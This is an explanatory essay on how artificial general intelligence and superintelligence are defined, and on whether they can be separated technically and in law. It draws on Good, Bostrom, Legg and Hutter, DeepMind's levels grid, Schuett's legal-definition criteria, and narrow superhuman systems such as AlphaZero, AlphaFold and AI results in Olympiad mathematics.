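# Artificial superintelligence and general intelligence: whether they can be separated in engineering and in law

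## What general intelligence and superintelligence mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the cognitive work people can do, at about human level. Artificial superintelligence (ASI, or superintelligence) usually means AI that greatly exceeds the best people in nearly all cognitive fields. Both contrast with narrow AI, which is capable in only one field or task, however well it performs there. A chess program is the standard example of narrow AI.

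AI companies sell chatbots, coding assistants and other products that are useful largely because they are general, meaning they can do many different tasks competently. Some researchers and lawmakers want to prevent or delay superintelligence. Doing this without losing the products would require developers to build what the products need without also building most of what superintelligence needs, and lawmakers to define superintelligence in a way that excludes the products. Whether either is possible depends on what "general intelligence" and "superintelligence" mean, and writers have used these terms inconsistently.

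### Good's machine and Bostrom's superintelligence

The idea is older than either term. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes the passage, including his conclusion that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

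Good's definition requires much more than his argument needs. The machine he defines surpasses people at everything, but it needs only one of its abilities, machine design, to build better machines. A system that was excellent at AI research but very poor at diplomacy would not meet the definition, yet by Good's reasoning it could still set off an intelligence explosion.

Most later writers start from the definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He described a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. He left open whether it is conscious and whether it is a digital computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else. He excluded companies and the scientific community because,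 although they can do things no individual could, they are not intellects, and in many fields they perform worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. This exclusion is hard to apply to AI, since a developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once. A thousand cooperating copies of a human-level model somewhat resemble both a network of computers, which can be a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition, and a company, which cannot.

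In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition makes the comparison with humans, whereas an earlier definition made it with the best human brains, and it doesn't specify whose interest counts. In his 2019 lecture *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks quotes another wording from the book and notes that Bostrom concedes it is vague. Wilks also explains that the definition has to mention many domains because machines already beat people in narrow ones, so a chess program would otherwise qualify.

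Bostrom's "practically every" is a weaker condition than Good's "all", and the exceptions could matter. A system that falls short only in machine design would be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense but could not start Good's explosion. The brilliant researcher who is no diplomat could start the explosion without being a superintelligence. Superintelligence and the process people expect to produce it are therefore logically independent, though they may well arrive together.

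Definitions of AGI have varied more. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) traces the term to a 1997 article on military technologies by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. From 2001, Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it among computer scientists as a term for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Murray Shanahan defines AGI by the ability to learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can, even if the system doesn't already have the skills. OpenAI's charter defines it by economically valuable work.

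Some definitions of "AGI" describe AI that exceeds human level. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a table of competing definitions, one of which requires an AI to "perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans". Bostrom would call that superintelligence, or something close to it. A contract, bill or speech that mentions AGI may therefore refer to either human-level AI or superintelligence, so a reader has to check the definition it uses.

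### One number for intelligence

Good and Bostrom compare machines with people, but Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that does not refer to people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they start with the informal statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then express each part of it mathematically.

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are strongly biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes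 its guess. Nearly any game, puzzle or test can be described this way. Because the environment determines the rewards, specifying the environment also specifies the goal.

The universal intelligence of an agent is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that gives the next action based on everything that has happened so far, and $\mu$ is one environment. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's performance, the total reward it can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards cannot exceed 1 in total, so performance lies between 0 and 1. $E$ is the set of all such environments that a computer program could describe, and the summation sign means adding up the agent's performance across all of them.

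There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally, and each is weighted by $2^{-K(\mu)}$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because no short program can. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments dominate the sum.

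Legg and Hutter's formula gives simpler environments more weight. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. People asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers but gives 58 as the next one, which would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. Under the formula's weighting, agents score higher on average if they prefer the simpler hypothesis, as people do here.

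A toy version shows how the sum behaves. Suppose there are only three environments, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

| Agent | Performance at weight 1/2 | Performance at weight 1/4 | Performance at weight 1/8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the simplest environment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| Uneven agent | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.4375 |
| Specialist in the most complex environment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |

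The specialist, which is perfect in the simplest environment and useless in the others, scores higher than the generalist, which is moderately good in all three. The uneven agent gets exactly the same score as the generalist, even though it fails completely in one environment. The last column alone therefore doesn't show which of these agents is narrow.

Legg and Hutter's full formula gives specialists lower scores than the toy version does. Their example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Chess is a fairly complex environment, so it has a small weight, and Deep Blue earns very little reward in any other environment. Its score is therefore "very low". They rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, and takes the action that looks best 90 per cent of the time. Generality does raise the score, but because the score is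 a total, it doesn't show how an agent reached it.

The scale has no threshold for superintelligence either. Its maximum is 0.875 in the toy case, and in the full version it is the score of AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the greatest expected reward. The paper's label for AIXI is "a super intelligent agent", which makes superintelligence the maximum of the scale. No real machine can reach it, because AIXI is not computable. If we instead measured people and set a threshold at their score, very different machines could cross it, such as one that is slightly better than people in every environment and one that is far better in a few simple environments but worse in all the others.

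Legg and Hutter's definition is difficult to use for measurement because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, which they call its main drawback. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness acknowledge that building a practical test from it "is not straightforward". The weights also depend somewhat on the programming language used to measure program length. Switching languages changes an environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable choices, but a difference of even ten bits can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

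*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in decision making across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as the justification for the formula. Without the razor, someone has to choose the weights, and the ranking depends on them. With equal weights of one third for the three toy environments, the first specialist's score drops to 0.33 while the generalist's rises to 0.5.

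### A grid in place of a number

Morris and colleagues rate performance and generality separately rather than adding everything into one score. Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. Combining the two gives a grid, shown here with the examples they chose in 2023. The first row, Level 0, is omitted because it covers things that are not AI, such as calculators.

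| Performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| Level 2, Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant | Competent AGI (empty in 2023) |
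| Level 3, Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | Expert AGI (empty in 2023) |
| Level 4, Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Virtuoso AGI (empty in 2023) |
| Level 5, Superhuman: better than every person | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence (empty in 2023) |

The bottom row of the grid, superhuman performance, has two cells, one for narrow systems and one for general systems. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is in the narrow cell because Morris and colleagues judge that it does this one task better than the world's top scientists. Artificial superintelligence is in the general cell. The grid needs a separate axis for generality because outperforming every human at one task is not enough for superintelligence.

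AGI and superintelligence, by contrast, share a column of the grid and differ only in performance. The grid's threshold for superintelligence is lower than Bostrom's. He required an intellect much smarter than the best human brains, while here a general system qualifies once it outperforms every person by any margin. Morris and colleagues add that such a system might also do things no human can, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals.

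Real systems perform at different levels on different tasks. A system is rated by its minimum performance over most tasks, so a Competent AGI could be superhuman at some of them. Morris and colleagues thought the language models of September 2023 were competent at short essays and simple code but still emerging at most tasks, including mathematics. A general model with a few superhuman skills is not yet a superintelligence on this scheme, but it is also not what people picture when they hear "human-level".

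Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their grid doesn't specify how much breadth a system needs to belong in the right-hand column. They offer no list of tasks and no benchmark, and they hesitate to name a pass mark, saying only that it would be a very high percentage and probably not 100. Showing that a system falls short is much easier, because it requires only some tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. This difference would help a company that didn't want its system classified as general.

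The grid's two columns may also be too few. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's objection that the grid treats generality as a binary property. Their own scheme, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has five levels based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. This seems to describe the world accurately, but it gives lawmakers four difficult lines to draw instead of one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades definitions of AGI on how well they could settle a dispute, credits the Levels framework with making generality explicit. It also finds that the framework needs to specify more fully how percentiles translate into levels, and that it lacks a fixed procedure for changing the levels or the choice of benchmarks. The laboratory that wrote the framework is also still involved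 in revising it.

Researchers are still working to fill the gap. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the grid with a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities an AGI should match. According to the paper, existing benchmarks do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed a score based on ten abilities.

### Autonomy as a third dimension

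Morris and colleagues use a separate scale for autonomy, which neither axis of the grid measures. Autonomy here means how far a system pursues a goal over many steps without human direction, and the scale has six levels. At the lowest level, a person does everything. At the next three, AI serves first as a tool for subtasks that a person fully controls, then as a consultant that takes on a substantive role when called on, and then as a collaborator on equal terms. At the fifth level, the AI drives the work and the person guides it or does parts of it. At the sixth, the AI is a fully autonomous agent.

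In their view, greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy workable but does not force anyone to use them. A developer could build an AGI and deploy it only as a consultant. An operator could also let a mediocre system run unsupervised. The same model can therefore have different levels of autonomy in different products, so autonomy depends partly on the software around the model and the people who set it up.

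Some definitions of AGI include autonomy. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems", and Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), makes autonomy part of full AGI. A system that answers any question better than any expert, but acts only when asked, would therefore be a superintelligence on the grid and yet arguably not even an AGI by OpenAI's wording.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

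Arguments about AGI and superintelligence often mix three separate questions: whether the concepts differ, whether one can exist without the other, and whether a rule could distinguish them.

Superhuman narrow AI, competent AGI and superintelligence are different concepts with their own cells on the grid, and a person could understand the differences without knowing how such systems work.

Technical separation means building or keeping the abilities wanted for everyday use without those that would lead to superintelligence. Whether engineers can do this is an empirical question that the grid can't answer, because the same training run can move a system towards two cells that are far apart. Morris and colleagues suspect a similar link for the ability to learn new skills. They think acquiring it may speed up progress to the next level, and they also require it for a system to count as general.

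Legal separation requires a rule that covers superintelligence, leaves everyday AI alone, and can be applied before harm is done. The last requirement rules out some otherwise usable definitions. If AGI is defined by how much labour a system has actually replaced, a regulator has to wait for deployment to find out whether the system qualifies. A test before deployment could settle the question if the definition instead required only the ability to replace that labour. Morris and colleagues prefer this second definition for reasons of measurement, and a regulator would have a stronger reason to prefer it because the rule has to apply before harm is done.

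For uranium, the conceptual, engineering and legal answers differ. Reactor fuel and weapons material are plainly different things, but they are hard to separate technically because the same centrifuges can make both. They can still be separated in law, since an inspector can measure how enriched a sample is and a treaty can name a percentage. A large part of the legal problem for AI is whether any property of a system could be measured and written into law in the same way.

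### What a legal definition has to do

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) sets out six requirements for legal definitions, drawn from European Union and United States law and from good legislative practice. The paper is about defining AI in general, but none of the requirements is specific to that term.

A definition must not be over-inclusive, meaning that it covers things the rule is not aimed at. In the EU this follows from the principle of proportionality, under which the Union may not do more than its objectives require. A definition must not be under-inclusive either, because a rule that misses things it is aimed at will not be effective. It must be precise enough to settle whether a given case falls under it, and people without expert knowledge should be able to understand it, at least in principle. Schuett traces the requirements of precision and understandability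 to the EU's principle of legal certainty and to the American vagueness doctrine. In 1926 the US Supreme Court condemned statutes so vague that people "must necessarily guess" at their meaning. As a matter of good practice, a definition should also be practicable, so that officials can apply it with little effort and with information they normally have, and flexible, so that it still works when the technology changes.

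Schuett judges that existing definitions of AI do badly on this list. Many cover any system that achieves goals in the world, which includes harmless game-playing programs. They exclude a self-driving car that fails to achieve its goals because it cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, even though people should worry about such a car.

The definitions of superintelligence have similar trouble. Good's is under-inclusive because it excludes a machine that is bad at even one intellectual activity. Bostrom's avoids that with "practically every" but is less precise, since a court would have to decide how many fields a system may fail in and what counts as "much smarter". Legg and Hutter's formula is precise, but no official could apply it and few citizens could understand it. The grid comes closest to a workable legal definition, because a system can be tested on a given task to find its percentile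 among skilled adults. Policymakers have used graded levels before. Schuett notes that authorities in the US and the EU adopted the standard six levels of driving automation, which are also the model for the levels of AGI. But the driving levels cover only one activity, and the grid's general column still has no agreed list of tasks.

Schuett advises lawmakers to leave the term "AI" out of the scope of a rule and instead name the sources of risk, which are technical approaches, applications and capabilities, preferably in combination. For AGI, he finds the first two unpromising, because nobody knows which technical approach will produce it and a list of applications makes little sense for a system with no particular application. The defining capability of AGI is generality, but he doubts that any definition of generality would meet the requirements for a legal definition, mainly because he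 expects it to be too vague. He therefore suggests that lawmakers name capabilities that could lead to AGI. They would then be regulating a precursor, which contributes materially to AGI but is not itself AGI.

Schuett's example is recursive self-improvement, which he defines as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". In his assessment, definitions by capability are precise, understandable, practicable and flexible, but they include both too much and too little. This one is easy to understand but has both faults. It covers AlphaZero, a board-game program that got good at chess by playing against itself. A model that writes the training code for a more capable successor falls outside the definition because it does not improve its own performance, even though a machine designing a better machine is exactly what Good described. A drafter could fix the second fault by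 referring to AI systems that do the research behind more capable AI systems, but that wording would also cover the coding assistants that AI companies' engineers use.

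## Superhuman systems in one field: chess, proteins and mathematics

In 2023, Morris and colleagues classified AI systems by performance and generality. They rated several narrow systems as superhuman but placed no general system above the lowest level. Superhuman results therefore do not require generality, at least in some fields. Chess and protein structure prediction are the clearest examples. Mathematics seemed to be a third until general-purpose models overtook the specialised ones.

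### Chess, where the rules supply the answers

DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. Its developers gave it the rules but no human games. It combines a neural network with a search. For each position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move, as a first guess at which moves are worth considering, and a value between −1 and 1, as a guess at who will win.

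To choose a move during training, the program runs 800 look-aheads from the current position. Each one follows a line of play, and at every position $s$ along the way the search picks the move $a$ with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the lines already tried through that move, and $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for it. $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, $N(s)$ is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. Suppose $c$ is 1 and the search has made 16 tries. A move with probability 0.6, 11 tries and an average value of 0.1 scores 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A move with probability 0.2, one try and an average value of 0 scores 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, so the search tries that one next. When a line reaches a new position, the network estimates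 its value, and the search updates the averages of all the moves that led there.

The program then plays a move, favouring those the search tried most, and repeats the process for the other side until the game ends. The rules determine the result, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network to bring its value for each position closer to the actual result, and its move probabilities closer to the share of the search spent on each move. Those shares are usually better than the network's first guess, because the search looks ahead. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats over millions of games.

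In DeepMind's own 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, a leading chess engine, and drew the rest. Some chess programmers thought the conditions were unfair to Stockfish. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so its strength came from choosing which positions to examine.

This method needs exact rules, because the program looks ahead by computing precisely which position follows each move. It also needs a clear test for winning, which let the program score millions of games without a human judge. A program that tried to learn to write condolence letters this way couldn't compute how the recipient would respond, and it would have no rule for deciding whether a letter had succeeded.

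*Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a program can be "general *and* strong". That description fits the method, since the same design learned chess, shogi and Go, but each resulting system is narrow. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play Go.

DeepMind followed AlphaZero with MuZero, which learns its own model of how a game works instead of starting with the rules. Volunteers used AlphaZero's approach to build the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, and Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to its fast search in 2020. The strongest chess engines still can't be used for anything but chess.

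### Proteins, where laboratories had measured the answers

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, the version that made the breakthrough in 2020, mainly on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of well over 100,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over decades. The system takes a protein's amino acid sequence and similar sequences from other organisms, which help because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves. From these sequences, it predicts the position of each atom and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

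AlphaFold learned from a large archive of known protein shapes because its developers, unlike AlphaZero's, had no exact rules that were practical to compute with. The organisers of CASP, a contest held every two years, tested it by comparing its predictions with shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its median score in 2020 was 92.4 out of 100. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, but all of its tasks still concern the shapes of molecules.

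### Mathematics at the Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42, and answers must be full proofs.

Google DeepMind's 2024 entry resembled AlphaZero and combined two systems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Lean served roughly the same purpose for AlphaProof as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero. AlphaGeometry 2 used a language model to guide a symbolic geometry engine. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) observes that systems of this kind relied heavily on computer checking to generate training data and to search through the enormous number of possible steps. People first had to translate the problems into Lean by hand, and the system took up to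 three days. It solved four problems and finished one point below the gold-medal cutoff.

A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI described its model as a general-purpose reasoner. Deep Think was a version of Google's general model Gemini, though Google had also given it a collection of good solutions and some hints on approaching Olympiad problems.

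| Year | System | Score out of 42 | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, using the IMO's marking rules |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Three former medallists, for OpenAI |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 each | Official IMO graders |
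| 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | Official IMO graders |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 42 | Other AI models, with three past medallists reviewing their audits |
| 2026 | Four models that the investor Deedy Das tested | 42 each | AI agents based on Claude |

Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). The scores in the table are not equally reliable. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that much of the press treated Das's results as equivalent to the official ones, although Claude-based agents had marked them. AI graders can be too generous. NVIDIA's AI graders gave its system about 32 points, while the official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from two problems on which the AI graders scored the proofs higher than the human graders did. The result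 for Claude Fable 5, from *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), is somewhat more reliable, because human medallists reviewed the audits and a proof missing any essential step got no points.

Progress was fast even allowing for this. The models that *MathArena* (2025) tested on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems scored below 40 per cent. Epoch AI was less impressed by that year's gold medals, and argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* that earlier models already had much of the necessary ability. Moshkov and colleagues mention that other researchers reached gold level on the 2025 problems by having publicly available models check and revise their own proofs.

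NVIDIA's 2026 entry helps separate the effects of specialisation and generality. The team trained two mathematical specialists from Nemotron 3 Ultra, a general model. For one of them, it used 414,890 examples of writing, checking and repairing proofs, starting from attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another general model. In the contest, the specialists and the original model together wrote 384 attempts at each problem, and the specialists judged each proof 16 times. If no attempt passed every judgement, all three models revised the best ones.

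Further training on proofs quickly raised the same model's score on a set of 133 problems, as judged by GPT-5.5. But the specialists began as general models, and one learned largely from another general model's work. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sells for general use, still did better on the contest problems. It may be a stronger model to begin with, so this doesn't show that specialising is a mistake, but a specialist's advantage can be smaller than the difference between one general model and another.

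### From contest problems to research

Olympiad problems have known solutions that a talented teenager can find in a few hours. AI results on harder problems were more mixed. In June 2026 the best AI model scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a test with previously unseen problems and strict standards of rigour. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that top mathematicians were still better.

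In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model was given roughly 4,000 problems and that each result took, on average, computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. OpenAI said it had expanded these evaluations because scores on its existing mathematics benchmarks had little room left to rise. OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, and one family can contain several results, so dividing 372 by 4,000 does not give a success rate.

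The manuscripts also vary in reliability. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them over a sign error and revised fourteen others a day after publication, and that about 42 per cent of the main results had a version in Lean. The group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Until mathematicians have read the results without a Lean version, there is only OpenAI's word that they are correct.

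### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. The function encodes how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis with an internal version of Claude. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no conventional paper. Alpöge posted a four-page note and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean.

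Computers have verified the proof. The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its main mathematical library, certified that "both the statement and the proof" are correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement needed its own check because proof checkers would also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's version of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers then confirmed the argument. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

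Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* answers the worry that one machine is checking another's work. Lean's checker is a small program that applies fixed logical rules, without the statistical guesswork of a language model. Programmers have written versions of the checker in several languages, so the versions are unlikely to share a bug.

The certificate covers the classical Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge also claims a proof of a more general version. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof but had not decided by December whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The Fields medallist James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands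 the proof.

Alpöge directed the work towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that used some mathematics beyond his command. Because they collaborated, the work is weak evidence of what the model could have done alone. The progress was still remarkably fast. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic did not expect the methods Claude was using to lead to a proof.

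In 2024 a specialised prover trained and searched for proofs in Lean. By 2026 a general model was finding the proofs and Lean was checking them, which narrow software still does more reliably than a language model could. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI's proof of a result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, announced in September, also has a full Lean version.

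### The argument for specialisation

These results are awkward for *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The paper argues that AI should specialise and that human intelligence is not general. On this view, people seem general to themselves because they judge by the tasks that mattered to their survival and cannot perceive the rest. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only compared with other people, since an ordinary computer can play far better.

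Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

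Both sides can be right, since they mean different things by "general". The dispute matters less than it seems for separating everyday AI from superintelligence, because office workers and customers want help with human tasks, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence compares machines with human brains. A system could do everything people do, and count as a superintelligence, while being very bad at most mathematically possible problems.

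Their argument for specialisation matters more in practice. A system has limited computing power, and any used on unrelated tasks is unavailable for the one that matters. Training a model on several tasks can also make it worse at each, when the tasks require conflicting changes to its parameters. They cite AlphaFold as their leading example and conclude that one AI should not fold both "our proteins" and "our laundry".

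They also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which proves that no learning algorithm is best on every problem. The theorem supports their argument less than they suggest, because it averages equally over all possible problems, including those with no pattern at all, and real problems are nothing like that. It leaves open whether one learner can be excellent at law, mathematics and conversation.

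Mathematics is a fair test because its clear goals and checkable answers ought to favour a specialist, yet general models did better. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply in two ways. They accept that training on many tasks helps when the tasks share structure, and proofs may well share a good deal with other careful writing and with programming. They also say that a general system can match a specialist if it develops specialised parts, as in models that send each query to a different subset of their parameters. That may be how large models work, but if a general model counts as specialised whenever it does well, the argument no longer implies that developers should build narrow systems.

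A stronger defence is that the contest was unequal, because AI companies have spent far more on general models than anyone has spent on a pure mathematics system. A specialist system with the same budget might win, but no published results show that anyone has tried this. The answer may not matter commercially, since a company can recover the cost of a general model from many kinds of customer.

Goldfeder and colleagues also have a broader goal than the word "specialisation" suggests. They want superhuman adaptable intelligence, a system that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks they cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. Each specialist it produced might be as harmless as a chess engine, but the learner itself would have the breadth that Shanahan's definition of AGI requires, with superhuman results, so someone trying to prevent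 superintelligence would have to worry about the learner.

### Which everyday tasks resemble chess

Some everyday tasks are closed like chess, meaning that the inputs have a fixed form and a program can check or score the answer. Examples include finding the fastest route, fitting meetings into a timetable and calculating tax from a completed form. Ordinary software already does these tasks, often better than any person, and they don't require a general model. Transcribing speech and filtering spam are closer to protein folding. They have no exact rules, but a system can learn from the huge number of correct examples people have produced.

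Mathematics shows that checkable answers make a narrow system possible but don't ensure that it stays the best. This may not matter for everyday purposes, because a narrow product only has to be good enough. A route planner is still useful even if a general model can also read maps.

Open-ended office work, such as finding somewhere for Friday's team dinner, is different. The assistant has to understand the request, work out who is coming, compare prices, remember that one colleague is vegetarian and write politely to a restaurant. It cannot simulate the colleagues' reactions as AlphaZero simulates a reply on the board, and no program can score the result. Conversation is even more open-ended, because the next message can be about anything and a good answer depends on who is asking.

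Such work does contain closed pieces, and a developer could hand each one to a specialist system. Goldfeder and colleagues propose something similar, in which specialists are combined into larger systems. For a fixed process, such as matching invoices to orders, an ordinary program can decide which specialist runs when. For requests in everyday language, a coordinator has to work out what the person wants, divide up the job and notice when a piece has gone wrong, which requires much of the breadth that the specialists were supposed to make unnecessary.

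## Experiments in making a model narrow

A developer could try to make the general model itself narrower instead of assembling an assistant from specialists. This could be done by training the model only on the wanted task or by removing unwanted abilities. Researchers have tried both, mostly on small models. They have become fairly good at removing knowledge of a subject, but general skills such as planning and reasoning are harder to remove, and superintelligence would depend more on those.

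### Skills that build on one another

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark point out in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) that the strongest AI system in a given field tends to be a general one. A model that writes good code can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking, which a coding assistant rarely needs to do. The three researchers therefore asked whether training on the narrow task alone could produce an equally strong system.

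The test used a puzzle about strings of ones and zeros. A network sees 64 digits and has to work out whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even, without being told which positions matter. There are four simple versions, each with its own four positions, and a composite version that uses all sixteen. A few extra digits at the front show which version to solve.

A network that has learned the simple versions can solve the composite one by combining their answers. If the four groups are odd, even, odd and odd, the total is odd. Without the simple versions, the network has to find the right 16 positions directly. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose four. A guess that gets 15 of the 16 positions right still predicts the answer no better than a coin toss.

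Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks with two hidden layers on a mixture of simple and composite examples, and 27 learned the composite puzzle within two billion examples, usually in fewer than 200 million. Another 40 networks of the same design saw only composite examples, and none learned the puzzle within two billion. When networks with one hidden layer were trained on the mixture, 19 out of 40 succeeded, and they took much longer. The better results with two layers fit the explanation that the first layer solves the simple puzzles and the second combines the answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the simple examples also helped the networks with only one hidden layer.

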